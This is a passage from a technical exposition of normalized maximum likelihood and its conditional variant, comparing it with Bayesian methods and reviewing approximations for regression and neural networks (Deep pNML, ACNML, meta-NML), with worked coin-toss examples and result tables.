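where $\hat\theta$ is the maximum likelihood estimate. If w is proportional to $\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}$, the second term no longer depends on the data, and it equals the logarithm of the volume in the formula for $C_n$. This choice of w is the Jeffreys prior, which gives equal weight to equal volumes. With it, the Bayesian and NML code lengths agree ever more closely as n grows, as long as the estimate stays away from the edges of the parameter range. The half-bit excess that remains for coins comes from the edges, where every toss is a head or every toss is a tail.

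The table gives the weight of the class of all coins after ten tosses, when the class and the fair coin both start at ½.

| Heads in ten tosses | NML | Bayes, Jeffreys prior | Bayes, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.989 |

The three methods pick the same winner in every row, and NML and the Jeffreys prior never differ by more than 0.03.

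This agreement does not depend on the worst-case criterion. Barron, Rissanen and Yu also looked for the code with the smallest average regret, which is a Bayesian mixture, and for smooth classes they found virtually the same answer. They add that these code lengths are the shortest possible for almost all typical data from almost all members of the class. The regret of roughly (k/2) log n therefore reflects the difficulty of learning k parameters rather than the effect of a few awkward sequences.

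Exact equality between NML and a Bayesian average is much rarer. The signed mixtures of Barron, Roos and Watanabe reproduce NML exactly for classes such as the coins, but they are Bayesian averages only when no weight is negative. Barron, Roos and Watanabe also point out that outside exponential families the Jeffreys prior can fall short of NML even for large samples, because on some data the curvature of the log-likelihood differs from its expected value.

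The interpretations also differ. A Bayesian weight of 0.60 is a degree of belief that the class contains the true source. In *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald (2007) sees it as an advantage that description length methods keep a clear meaning even when the modeller knows that no candidate is true. On his reading, the weight only measures how well a class has compressed the data.

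If one of the candidate classes contains the true source, the method picks it with probability approaching one as the sample grows. When all of them are wrong, the method can keep choosing a poor class even as more data arrive. Grünwald and Roos report examples with infinitely many classes in which both description length methods and Bayesian methods choose a suboptimal class at every large sample size. In linear regression, a similar problem can arise even with finitely many classes. The best class eventually wins, but the chosen one may still be arbitrarily bad at fairly large sample sizes. One proposed repair for Bayesian methods reduces the influence of the data by raising every likelihood to a power below 1, which a separate procedure learns from the data.

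### Data that did not occur

NML depends on data sets that could have occurred but did not. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets eight heads and two tails, with a tail on the last toss. The plan may have been to toss ten times, or it may have been to stop at the second tail. Under both plans a coin with parameter θ gives the sequence probability $\theta^8(1-\theta)^2$, so a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives the class of all coins a weight of 0.67 either way. The NML sum for the second plan runs over sequences of every length. Grouped by the number of heads, h, it is

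$$\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}(h+1)\left(\frac{h}{h+2}\right)^{h}\left(\frac{2}{h+2}\right)^{2}.$$

For large h the terms shrink only about as fast as 0.54/h, so their sum is infinite and NML does not exist. The same ten tosses give the class a weight of 0.60 under one plan and an undefined weight under the other.

This violates the *likelihood principle*, which holds that only the probabilities of the observed data should affect an inference. The Jeffreys prior violates it too, because it is computed from the Fisher information, which is an average over data that might have occurred.

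NML depends on the plan for when to stop collecting data because its goal is defined by the worst case, and a different plan has different worst cases. Reserving probability for data that never occur does not by itself create this dependence. Any code has to reserve codewords for messages nobody sends, and Grünwald and Roos make the corresponding point about fit. Because the probabilities of all possible data sets must sum to one, a class that fits some data well has to fit other data worse, which prevents overfitting. But a Bayesian average with a fixed prior also sums to one, and it does not depend on the stopping plan. Anyone who wants NML's worst-case guarantee has to accept the dependence, but there is little reason to accept it just to learn about a coin from ten tosses.

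### Infinite complexity and luckiness functions

Infinite sums also occur without odd stopping rules, for example with the normal distributions that have an unknown mean μ and a known standard deviation σ. For any single observation x, the best-fitting distribution is centred on x and gives it density $1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$. This density is the same for every x, so its integral over the real line is infinite. The corresponding integral for more observations is also infinite. Grünwald and Roos note that the same happens for nearly every parametric class whose outcomes have no upper or lower limit.

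One way out is to accept only data whose sample mean lies between two limits a and b. The normalising integral is then

$$\frac{(b-a)\sqrt n}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}.$$

With σ = 1 and a hundred observations, limits of −10 and 10 give a complexity of 6.3 bits, and limits of −1,000 and 1,000 give 13.0. Higher complexity counts against a model class when it is compared with others, so someone could make the class lose by widening the limits. Grünwald and Roos reject setting limits as a remedy because there is no basis for choosing them.

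They prefer a *luckiness function* v(θ), a non-negative weight on the parameters, which changes the distribution to

$$p_v(x^n) = \frac{\max_\theta p_\theta(x^n)\,v(\theta)}{\int\max_\theta p_\theta(y^n)\,v(\theta)\,dy^n}.$$

If v is constant, the result is ordinary NML. Otherwise the regret varies with the data, and it is smaller when the user is "lucky" and the data favour parameters for which v is large.

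For the normal distributions, a bell-shaped function $v(\mu) = e^{-\mu^2/2\tau^2}$ makes the normalising integral finite, with value $\sqrt{1+n\tau^2/\sigma^2}$. With σ = 1, τ = 10 and a hundred observations, the regret is 6.6 bits if the sample mean is 0, 7.4 bits if it is 10, 13.1 bits if it is 30 and 24.7 bits if it is 50. The regret keeps rising as the sample mean moves away from zero, without a cut-off. *Normalized Maximum Likelihood with Luckiness for Multivariate Normal Distributions* (2017) extends the approach to several dimensions.

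The luckiness function v can be criticised as a disguised prior. Grünwald and Roos concede that the user has to choose v, often partly subjectively, but they see two differences from a prior. A luckiness function need not have a finite integral, and a user can assign a parameter a large value without believing it is true, perhaps only hoping that simple parameters will predict well enough while data are scarce. The *Lasso*, a popular regression method that penalises large coefficients, is an example, because its penalty is minus the logarithm of a luckiness function.

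In the normal example, though, the difference is only one of interpretation, because $p_v$ equals the Bayesian average with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Such exact equality is rare. Anyone who finds that prior arbitrary should find the luckiness function equally arbitrary.

Grünwald and Roos's advice leaves less room for choice. They recommend a constant v if it gives a finite complexity, unless the user has clear prior knowledge or a preference. If the complexity is infinite, they suggest using the first m observations to define the function, $v(\theta) = p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_m)$. The class is then fitted to all the data, but the normalisation runs only over the later observations. For normal distributions with an unknown mean, one initial observation is enough to make the complexity finite. This removes the need to choose τ, but the result then depends on which observations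 came first.

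## Predicting one new label

Conditional NML predicts the label of a new input, the *query point*, from N labelled examples. For each possible label, the forecaster adds the query point with that label to the original training data, refits the model by maximum likelihood, and records the probability that the refitted model assigns to the added label. Dividing each recorded probability by the sum of all of them gives the predicted probability of each label.

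Suppose a photograph shows either a cat or a dog. If the model refitted with the label "cat" gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and the model refitted with "dog" gives "dog" a probability of 0.6, the prediction is 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 for a cat and 0.4 for a dog. In general, let $\hat\theta_y$ be the parameters that best fit the training data together with the query point x labelled y. Then

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\hat\theta_y}(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}p_{\hat\theta_{y'}}(y'\mid x)}.$$

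Other names for this method are predictive NML, pNML and CNML. Rissanen and Roos considered it as a way to make NML easier to compute. Fogel and Feder (2018) later gave it a separate justification in *Universal Supervised Learning for Individual Data*.

### What the reference learner may know

Fogel and Feder make no assumption about where the data come from, and an adversary may even choose the missing label. No forecaster can guarantee a low log loss under those conditions, so they measure regret, which compares the forecaster's log loss with that of a reference learner that is given the missing label but must use a single model from the class.

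If we also knew which example was the query point when choosing the reference, we could ignore the training data and pick whichever member gives that one label the highest probability. For a coin, we would pick a two-headed coin if the next toss is heads and a two-tailed coin if it is tails. The forecaster would then do best to give heads a probability of one half every time. Its regret would be 1 bit however many tosses it had seen, so the training data would be useless.

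Fogel and Feder therefore give the reference all N + 1 labelled examples without marking the query point. The reference can then do no better than fit all of them together, which gives $\hat\theta_y$. The forecaster's problem is

$$\min_q\max_y\left[\log p_{\hat\theta_y}(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x)\right].$$

By Shtarkov's argument, the solution is conditional NML, which has the same regret for every label. That common value is the *predictive regret*,

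$$\Gamma=\log\sum_y p_{\hat\theta_y}(y\mid x).$$

In the photograph example, Γ is $\log_2 1.5 = 0.58$ bits.

Γ cannot be negative. The fit to the training data alone already maximizes the training likelihood, so refitting with an added label cannot lower that label's probability. The recorded probabilities therefore add up to at least 1, and to exactly 1 when the new label does not change the fit. Since no probability exceeds 1, Γ is at most the logarithm of the number of possible labels, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question.

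*Misspecified Universal Learning* (Vituri and Feder, 2026) restates the result with a formula that maximises the probability of the new label alone. For independent data, the formula as written describes the reference that is too strong, so readers should take θ to be the fit to all the data. The paper also describes the known results for predictions with inputs as partial.

### Ignorance and a known coin flip

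Suppose a coin has produced g successes and n failures, where n now counts only the failures. Adding a success moves the best-fitting θ to (g + 1)/(g + n + 1), which is also the probability that the refitted coin gives to a success. Adding a failure gives failure a probability of (n + 1)/(g + n + 1). The two numbers add up to (g + n + 2)/(g + n + 1), so

$$q(\text{success})=\frac{g+1}{g+n+2},\qquad \Gamma=\log\frac{g+n+2}{g+n+1}.$$

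The prediction is Laplace's rule of succession, which a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also use.

For an untossed coin, the rule gives a probability of 0.5 and Γ is 1 bit, the maximum. After 50 successes and 50 failures, the probability is again 0.5, but Γ is only 0.014 bits. Γ therefore distinguishes two cases that have the same probability. For coins, Γ depends only on the number of tosses, so it is also 0.014 bits after 100 successes and no failures, when the predicted probability of success is 0.99.

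A small Γ does not mean a small loss. For the fair coin, the loss is still about 1 bit per toss, and Γ is small because the reference's loss is nearly as large.

Learning takes more data when there are more possible outcomes. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation*, derived the same predictor in a different way. They show that with K possible outcomes and N observations, the predictor adds 1 to every count. Γ is then log((N + K)/(N + 1)), which after ten observations is 0.13 bits for a coin and 0.54 bits for a six-sided die.

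When each case comes with an input, Γ varies between query points. Fogel and Feder simulated a class in which the probability of a positive label takes one value below a threshold and another above it, with the threshold and both probabilities unknown. Γ was highest near the true threshold, where one new label can shift the fitted threshold and change the prediction sharply. This region of high Γ narrowed as the training set grew, and outside it Γ fell roughly as 1/N. Γ was also higher on the side of the threshold with fewer examples.

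### Three forecasts after a single head

After one head, conditional NML gives a second head a probability of 2/3. Refitting to HH gives θ = 1, so the new head has probability 1, while refitting to HT gives θ = ½, so the new tail has probability ½. Sequential NML, which compares the likelihoods of the whole sequences, gives 0.8, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.75.

Sequential NML includes the probability of the earlier data when scoring a new label, while conditional NML leaves it out. If the new label is a tail, the best-fitting θ moves from 1 to ½, which halves the probability of the head already observed. This lowers the tail's score only under sequential NML, so conditional NML gives a less extreme forecast.

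| Tosses so far | Conditional NML | Sequential NML | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Seven heads, three tails | 0.667 | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| Ten heads | 0.917 | 0.966 | 0.955 |

The names are easy to confuse. According to Mourtada and Gaïffas, the early work on sequential NML called the two methods SNML-1 (conditional NML) and SNML-2, and later papers call SNML-2 just SNML.

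Fogel and Feder describe a family of predictors that includes conditional NML. They treat the training data as a filter that removes the members of the class that fit badly, and then give each label the highest probability that any remaining member allows. Mathematically, this amounts to giving the training data a weight λ in each refit. For coins the prediction becomes

$$\frac{\lambda g+1}{\lambda(g+n)+2}.$$

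With λ = 1 this is Laplace's rule, and with λ = 2 it is the "add ½" rule that corresponds to the Jeffreys prior. As λ grows, the prediction approaches the observed frequency. With λ = 0 the data have no effect and the prediction is always one half, as it was with the earlier reference that assigned probability 1 to whichever label occurred.

*Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts*, by Liu, Attias and Roy, develops a different method, contextual NML, for inputs that arrive one at a time. For each candidate label, contextual NML considers every way in which later inputs could depend on the labels before them. For each of these ways, it adds up the maximum likelihoods of all the label sequences that could follow. It then takes the worst case, which is the largest sum.

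On the last round, no future inputs remain, and contextual NML normalises the likelihood of the whole sequence. After a single head with one toss left, it therefore gives a second head probability 0.8, as sequential NML does. The optimality theorem for contextual NML thus does not apply to conditional NML. Liu, Attias and Roy leave open the problem of finding an algorithm that needs less computation and still has provable guarantees.

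### Is the comparison fair?

Fogel and Feder worried that their criterion might be "unfair", because the forecaster's prediction can depend on which example is the query point and the reference's cannot. They also worried that the solution might depend too much on one particular input. They proposed an alternative: leave out each of the N + 1 examples in turn, predict its label from the others, and average the regret. The reference would still fit all the examples at once, but both it and the forecaster would be evaluated on every example.

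They could not find the best predictor for this version, but they bounded its worst-case regret in two ways. One bound, which holds only when all the inputs are different, is the regret of plain NML on the whole sequence, divided by N + 1. The other is the largest possible average of conditional NML's Γ over the examples left out.

Mourtada and Gaïffas give a more reassuring answer for data that are independent draws from a single source. The query point is then no different on average from the other examples, so the reference's expected loss on it equals its expected average loss over all N + 1 examples. The reference minimises exactly that average. Its expected loss is therefore no higher than that of the best fixed member of the class, and the forecaster's loss exceeds the reference's by Γ. It follows that

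$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss of conditional NML}]-\min_\theta\mathbb{E}[\text{loss of }p_\theta]\le\mathbb{E}[\Gamma].$$

This holds even if the source lies outside the model class. For a coin that has been tossed ten times, the bound is 0.13 bits. Maximum likelihood has no such bound. If all ten tosses land heads, it assigns tails a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite if the next toss lands tails.

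However, conditional NML is not the best method by this average measure. For normal distributions with an unknown mean and a known standard deviation σ, its excess loss is at most log(1 + 1/N), and comes close to this bound if the data vary much less than σ implies. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that the lowest possible worst-case excess loss is half this bound. The Bayesian forecast with a uniform prior achieves it by using a narrower distribution around the same mean.

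The average guarantee also requires the query point to come from the same source as the training data. Fogel and Feder's guarantee covers every query point, including one unlike anything in the training set, but only relative to their reference.

### Linear regression

In linear regression the label y is a number, and the model class predicts $x^\top\theta$ plus normal noise with a known standard deviation σ. Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019), in *A New Look at an Old Problem*, solved this case exactly. Let $\hat y$ be the ordinary least-squares prediction for the query point, and let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs. Adding the query point with label y pulls the fitted value from $\hat y$ towards y, and the remaining gap is

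$$\frac{y-\hat y}{1+h},\qquad h=x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x.$$

The probability density that each refit gives to its own label therefore traces a bell curve around $\hat y$, with the usual height but 1 + h times the usual width. The area under it is 1 + h. After normalisation, the prediction is a normal distribution with mean $\hat y$ and standard deviation σ(1 + h), and

$$\Gamma=\log(1+h).$$

Bibas and colleagues describe the variance as growing by this factor, but by their own formula it is the standard deviation.

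The quantity h is closely related to *leverage*, which statisticians use to find unusual inputs. Suppose someone fits a straight line to points with inputs −1, 0 and 1. For a new label, Γ is 0.42 bits at input 0, 0.87 bits at 1 and 2.5 bits at 3, where the predicted standard deviation is 5.8 times σ. Γ has no upper limit here, because the label can be any real number.

Γ measures uncertainty about which member of the model class to use. It does not show whether a straight line is a sensible model, because the training labels do not appear in the formula for h. Suppose the true curve is $y=x^2$, and the training data are 500 points at x = −1 and 500 at x = 1, all with the label 1. The fitted line predicts 1 at x = 0, where the true value is 0, but Γ is only 0.0014 bits because every line that fits the data well makes nearly the same wrong prediction.

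With many inputs, the direction of the query point matters. Bibas and colleagues rewrite the formula as

$$\Gamma=\log\left(1+\frac1N\sum_i\frac{(x^\top u_i)^2}{\eta_i}\right),$$

where the $u_i$ are perpendicular directions and $\eta_i$ is the mean squared size of the training inputs along $u_i$. Γ is small if the query point lies mostly along directions in which the training inputs are large. The authors argue that a model with more parameters than training examples can therefore still predict well at some query points. They fitted polynomials to ten random points, with a slight penalty on large coefficients. A polynomial of degree ten, which has eleven coefficients, predicted about as well near the training points as one of degree three. For both, Γ was low near the training points and grew with distance from them.

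If the training inputs have no component in some direction, the corresponding $\eta_i$ is zero, and without a penalty Γ is infinite for any query point that has a component in that direction. In the extreme case, there is no training data, and conditional NML is plain NML for a single observation. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* points out that this distribution does not exist for linear regression.

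### When the class can fit any label

The same problem affects classification, where it is the main weakness of conditional NML. Zhou and Levine (2020), in *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood*, illustrate it with logistic regression on points in a plane. Logistic regression separates two classes with a straight line, and its probabilities become more extreme with distance from that line. At one query point, the model fitted to the training data gave one label a high probability. Conditional NML gave both labels nearly equal probabilities, because either was consistent with the training data. Its predictions were close to uniform over most of the plane away from the training points.

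A small example shows why. Two blue points lie at (−1, ½) and (−1, −½), and two orange points at (1, ½) and (1, −½). A vertical line halfway between them separates the colours perfectly, and making the predicted probability change more steeply across the line always improves the fit. The fitted model therefore gives a query point at (−1, 3) a probability of almost 1 of being blue. But a tilted line can put that point on the orange side without misclassifying any training point. Refitting with the query point labelled either blue or orange can therefore give that label a probability arbitrarily close to 1, so conditional NML predicts one half for each colour and Γ is 1 bit.

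At (−3, 0), directly behind the blue points, no straight line can separate the query point and the orange points from both blue points. The refit with an orange label therefore gives orange a probability of only 0.42, while the refit with a blue label gives blue a probability of 1. The prediction is 0.70 for blue, and Γ is 0.51 bits. Many query points equally far from the nearest training points get a prediction of one half, so Γ depends on what the model class can fit and not simply on distance.

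A sufficiently flexible class can fit any label at any new point. Conditional NML then gives each label probability one half at every new point, even one surrounded by a thousand blue points. This is consistent with the minimax theorem, since the reference is chosen from the same class and can also match any label, but the forecast is no better than one made without data.

Flexible classes also make the definition ambiguous, because several members may fit the enlarged data equally well but give the new label different probabilities. Fogel and Feder suggest averaging over the tied members or using whichever one a fixed training procedure finds. Zhou and Levine suggest using the tied member that gives the proposed label the highest probability, which makes the prediction even more cautious.

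Combining a flexible class with simpler ones does not solve the problem, because a single class that can fit anything is enough to make the combined prediction less confident. Fogel and Feder propose computing conditional NML for each of k classes, giving each label the highest probability it gets from any of them, and normalising again. This adds at most log k to the regret. But if a simple class gives blue 0.95 and orange 0.05, and a flexible class gives each 0.5, the highest values are 0.95 for blue and 0.5 for orange, so the combined probability of blue drops to 0.66.

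### Regularised refits and the return of the prior

The usual response is to constrain each refit. Zhou and Levine maximise the likelihood multiplied by a factor v(θ) that favours small parameters. They then record the probability of the new label and normalise as before. In their logistic regression example, a stronger penalty on large weights made the predictions less cautious.

Zhou and Levine say that others call this approach luckiness NML. In the formula with a luckiness function v that Grünwald and Roos use, however, v also multiplies the likelihood that goes into the normalisation. Mourtada and Gaïffas likewise include the weight in both places:

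$$q_v(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\hat\theta_y}(y\mid x)\,v(\hat\theta_y)}{\sum_{y'}p_{\hat\theta_{y'}}(y'\mid x)\,v(\hat\theta_{y'})}.$$

A label now also loses probability if fitting it requires unlikely parameters. The choice of formula can change the predicted value as well as the uncertainty around it. In the thesis *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data*, Bibas (2024) derives a version of linear regression with a luckiness function that favours short parameter vectors. Where the training inputs give little information, its predictions lie closer to zero than those of ordinary regression with a penalty.

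Regularisation allows a strong guarantee for logistic regression. Suppose the inputs have d dimensions and length at most R, and the method is compared with parameter vectors of length at most B. Mourtada and Gaïffas show that the expected excess loss of their penalised version is at most of order $(d+B^2R^2)/N$. They cite a proof that no method that must predict with a single member of the class can in general do better than the smaller of $BR/\sqrt N$ and $de^{BR}/N$. If BR is 10, then $B^2R^2$ is 100, while $e^{BR}$ is about 22,000. Their method needs only two refits for each query point, and they offer it as an alternative that takes less computation than Bayesian averaging, which usually requires sampling many parameter values.

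Bibas also considers a hard limit for linear regression with more parameters than examples. Many parameter vectors then fit the training data exactly, and he excludes every vector longer than the shortest of these. The shortest vector predicts some value $\hat y$ at the query point. To fit a different label y as well, its squared length would have to grow by

$$\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{\lVert x_\perp\rVert^2},$$

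where $x_\perp$ is the part of the query point perpendicular to all the training inputs. If this part is small, even a slight departure from $\hat y$ needs a much longer vector, which the limit rules out. Bibas uses this to put an upper bound on Γ, which would otherwise be infinite.

All these remedies bring back something like a prior, as luckiness functions do for plain NML, and Γ can depend heavily on it. For a coin, setting $v(\theta)=\theta^a(1-\theta)^a$ has the same effect as adding $a$ imaginary heads and $a$ imaginary tails to every refit. With Zhou and Levine's formula, the prediction for an untossed coin is still one half, but Γ falls from 1 bit to 0.42 bits when $a$ is 1. When $a$ is 50, Γ is 0.014 bits, the same as after a hundred real tosses without $v$. A large enough $a$ therefore makes Γ indicate little uncertainty about a coin that has never been tossed, when there is no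 data to show that $a$ is too large.

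## Approximating the prediction for neural networks

Exact conditional NML needs a full retraining for each possible label of each query point. Refitting a coin model takes a single division, but a neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training it can take hours. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 10,000 test images, so exact predictions for all of them would take 100,000 trainings. Users would also have to keep the whole training set for as long as they used the model. Plain NML is even harder to compute because its sum runs over all possible data sets, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) still calls it intractable for most practical models, including deep networks.

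A large network can fit any label at a new point, so exact conditional NML would give every label the same probability, and more computing power alone would not help. An approximation therefore has to limit how much each refit can change the network as well as reduce the computation it needs. The main methods, published between 2019 and 2024, do both, so it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from NML and how much from the limits.

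### Fine-tuning the last layers

Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019), in *Deep pNML*, kept the training set but shortened the refit. They first trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). Then, for each test image and each label, they added the labelled image to the training set, trained for ten more epochs, and recorded the probability the network gave that label. These refits updated only the last few layers, which have 37,504 weights in total. With ten labels, the refits take 100 epochs per image, or a million for the whole test set.

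Log loss here is in base 10, so giving each of the ten categories a probability of one tenth produces a loss of 1. The average loss fell from 0.194 for the ordinary network to 0.167, while accuracy stayed at 91.8 per cent. Most of the gain came from avoiding very large losses, and the standard deviation of the loss fell from 0.822 to 0.314. The reference learner, which fine-tunes with the true label, had an average loss of 0.027, so the average Γ was 0.140.

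Ten epochs of fine-tuning with the true label corrected most of the ordinary network's mistakes, reducing the share of misclassified images from 8.2 to 1.3 per cent. Γ still helped identify reliable predictions. It was below 0.23 for about 70 per cent of the test images, and the predictions for these images were 99 per cent accurate. Γ also separated CIFAR-10 photographs from images of random noise better than the network's highest probability did.

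In another experiment, Bibas and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random ones and trained a different network until it fitted every label. The average Γ on the test images was 0.49 with no random labels, 0.81 when each label had a 20 per cent chance of being random, and between 0.86 and 0.91 at higher levels of noise. When every label was random, conditional NML reduced the ordinary network's loss from 6.29 to 1.28, but a forecaster who ignored the training data would have had a loss of 1.

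The average Γ of 0.49 for clean labels is three and a half times the 0.140 from the first experiment on the same test images. The second network was less accurate, at 84 per cent, and was fine-tuned with a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times larger. Averages of Γ from differently trained networks are therefore not directly comparable.

The model class also depends on how many layers may change. If no layer can change, the class contains only the trained network, and Γ is zero everywhere. Bibas and colleagues treated each number of layers as defining a separate class and combined the predictions using Fogel and Feder's rule for several classes. They report that the combination did better than any single class.

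In his thesis, Bibas avoids fine-tuning by deriving a formula for Γ in a single-layer network. The formula also works for the last layer of a deep network, without any change to the network's design or training. According to this formula, Γ is small if the query point lies along directions in which the training inputs are large, or if it lies far from the boundary between the labels. The second condition could make Γ small even where data are scarce, because networks often give unfamiliar inputs extreme probabilities, which places them far from the boundary. Bibas nevertheless reports state-of-the-art results in detecting unfamiliar images.

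### Replacing the training set with a Gaussian

Zhou and Levine designed amortized conditional NML (ACNML) to avoid needing the training data at query time. A regularised refit maximises the sum of three terms: the log-likelihood of the training data, the log of the factor v(θ) that favours small weights, and the log-probability of the new label. The first two terms don't depend on the query point, and if v is a Bayesian prior, they sum to the log-posterior plus a constant. The exact posterior could therefore replace the training data without changing the answer.

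Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, so Zhou and Levine use a Gaussian approximation q(θ), which they fit once, and solve

$$\hat\theta_y=\arg\max_\theta\left[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\log q(\theta)\right]$$

for each label y. The user has to store only the mean and spread of the Gaussian. At query time, the method starts from the mean and takes five or ten gradient steps per label, using one image instead of the whole training set. All the weights can change, but the Gaussian penalises changes that would spoil the fit to the training data. What is lost is the true shape of the training loss, which the Gaussian describes well only near the trained network. If an unlikely label requires a large change in the weights, the penalty may be far too weak or too strong.

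Zhou and Levine argue that the changes will be small when there are many training examples. Let $\hat\theta$ be the best fit to n examples, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of their average log-likelihood. One more example moves the best fit to approximately

$$\hat\theta-\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\log p_{\hat\theta}(y\mid x).$$

The gradient on the right gives the direction in which the new example alone would move the fit, and H measures how much the existing data limit that movement. Statisticians call this rate of change an *influence function*. After five heads in ten tosses, the formula predicts that one more head will move θ from 0.5 to 0.55, while the exact value is 6/11, or about 0.545. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, it predicts 0.505, and the exact value is about 0.50495. The error is about ninety times smaller with ten times as much data.

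Zhou and Levine adapt an existing theorem to show that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n² in general, and that the error in the predicted log-probabilities shrinks with it. The theorem assumes that the training loss is smooth and convex, so that it has a single valley, and that H always has an inverse. Logistic regression on the four coloured points from the previous section violates these conditions, because the fit keeps improving as the weights grow, so no setting is best. A penalty on large weights would make that example meet the conditions, but not a deep network, whose training loss has many valleys. Zhou and Levine acknowledge that the theorem gives no formal guarantee for deep networks.

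The Gaussian they fit to the path of the weights during training also needs a scaling factor, because its spread depends on the learning rate. They multiply log q(θ) by 1/α, so a larger α allows larger changes to the weights. They mention that α could be chosen to match full retraining on held-out images, but in the experiments they tried five values between 0.25 and 2 and kept the largest that did not noticeably worsen accuracy or log loss on held-out data. This gave 0.5 for one network and 1.5 for another.

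### Rotated digits and corrupted photographs

Zhou and Levine tested whether ACNML's confidence matched its accuracy. They sorted the predictions by confidence into twenty groups of equal size, measured the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. This average is the *expected calibration error*. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

In the first test, they trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and rotated the test digits. ACNML was clearly better calibrated at large rotations than both the ordinary network and a Bayesian average that used the same posterior. On upright and slightly rotated digits, it was underconfident and less well calibrated than the other two methods.

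The second test used CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at increasing levels of severity. On the severe corruptions, ACNML again had much lower calibration error than the other methods and about the same accuracy. Results on uncorrupted photographs were mixed, as the table shows for two network designs, VGG16 and WideResNet. The Bayesian methods and the ACNML versions in the table use the same two Gaussians, SWAG-D and KFAC-Laplace.

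| Method | Calibration error, VGG16 | Calibration error, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Single network with averaged weights | 4.30% | 0.99% |
| Bayesian average, SWAG-D | 2.84% | 0.42% |
| ACNML, SWAG-D | 1.15% | 1.22% |
| Bayesian average, KFAC-Laplace | 0.97% | 1.11% |
| ACNML, KFAC-Laplace | 3.61% | not reported |

With VGG16, changing the Gaussian approximation to the posterior tripled ACNML's calibration error. Switching from Bayesian averaging to ACNML lowered the error with SWAG-D but raised it with KFAC-Laplace.

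Zhou and Levine also compared ACNML with five epochs of fine-tuning per label on MNIST, this time allowing every layer to change. Fine-tuning is closer to exact conditional NML because it uses the real training data. ACNML had the larger normalising sum on almost all of the ordinary test digits they sampled, so its refits were less constrained. On strongly rotated digits, ACNML was better calibrated than fine-tuning because it was more cautious. Since ACNML is the less faithful approximation, its success there is weak evidence for conditional NML itself. Any method that lowered confidence on all images would have improved calibration on those that networks often get wrong and worsened it on easy ones.

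With VGG16 on a single graphics card, ACNML took 0.37 seconds per image. Each epoch of fine-tuning took 102 seconds, and an ordinary prediction took 0.0013 seconds. For 10,000 images, ACNML would take about an hour, one epoch of fine-tuning per image nearly twelve days, and ordinary prediction 13 seconds. ACNML's running time grows with the number of labels but not with the size of the training set.

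### One gradient step per label

In reinforcement learning, an agent needs rewards for thousands of states, and the training data change as it explores. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) developed meta-NML for this setting and used it to train simulated robots. Meta-NML trains the network in advance so that it is easy to refit.

The preparation, called *meta-training*, turns each training example into two practice tasks. One adds a copy of the example to the data with the label "success", and the other adds a copy with the label "failure". Meta-training searches for starting weights θ from which a single gradient step gives a good fit on these tasks. For a new query point x, the method then takes one step for each label y,

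$$\theta_y=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L\big(\mathcal D\cup(x,y);\,\theta\big),$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the training data, L is the loss and η is the step size. It records the probability of each added label and normalises as usual. The user has to keep both the starting weights and the training data, because the step uses a sample of the data. The refit stops long before it converges. All the practice tasks also use points from the training set, so there is no guarantee that one step will be enough at a very different state.

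Adding a single query point to a large data set hardly affects training. With 2,048 examples in batches of 32, only one batch in 64 would contain the query point. Li and colleagues therefore put it in every batch and reduce its weight so that the overall objective stays the same.

Their other adjustment does change the objective. They multiply the loss on each training example by

$$\exp(-2.3\,d/\lambda),$$

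where d is its distance from the query point. The weight is 1 at the query point, 0.1 at distance λ and 0.01 at distance 2λ. Li and colleagues tuned λ separately for each task, and in one maze they tried 0.5 and 1.

The choice of λ can change the prediction a great deal. Suppose the model predicts a single probability of success for the whole area around the query point, and the only data are ten failures at distance 0.5. With λ = 0.5, each failure has weight 0.1, so together they count as one failure, and conditional NML gives success a probability of 0.33. With λ = 1, they count as 3.2 failures and the probability is 0.19. Without the weighting, it would be 0.08.

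Meta-NML took 0.008 to 0.009 seconds per input, compared with 15 to 21 seconds for fine-tuning and about 0.0004 seconds for an ordinary prediction. In the maze tasks, one round of reinforcement learning with 1,000 new states took 39 seconds with meta-NML and 24 seconds with the ordinary classifier. Li and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning would have taken more than four hours.

There is less evidence that one gradient step approximates conditional NML well. In a maze, Li and colleagues compared meta-NML with ideal values calculated by dividing the maze into cells and treating the outcomes in each cell as flips of a separate coin. The two looked similar in the areas the agent had visited, and extra gradient steps brought them closer. But the ideal values are exact only for a table of independent cells, whereas a neural network generalises between neighbouring states. Meta-training clearly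 mattered, since a single step from ordinary starting weights led to much worse performance on the task.

### Estimating the refit with a formula

Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi (2024), in *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions*, do without refitting. Their method, IF-COMP, uses the influence function to estimate the probability that each label would have after a refit:

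$$p^*_y=\hat p_y\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{n}\,g_y^\top G^{-1}g_y\right).$$

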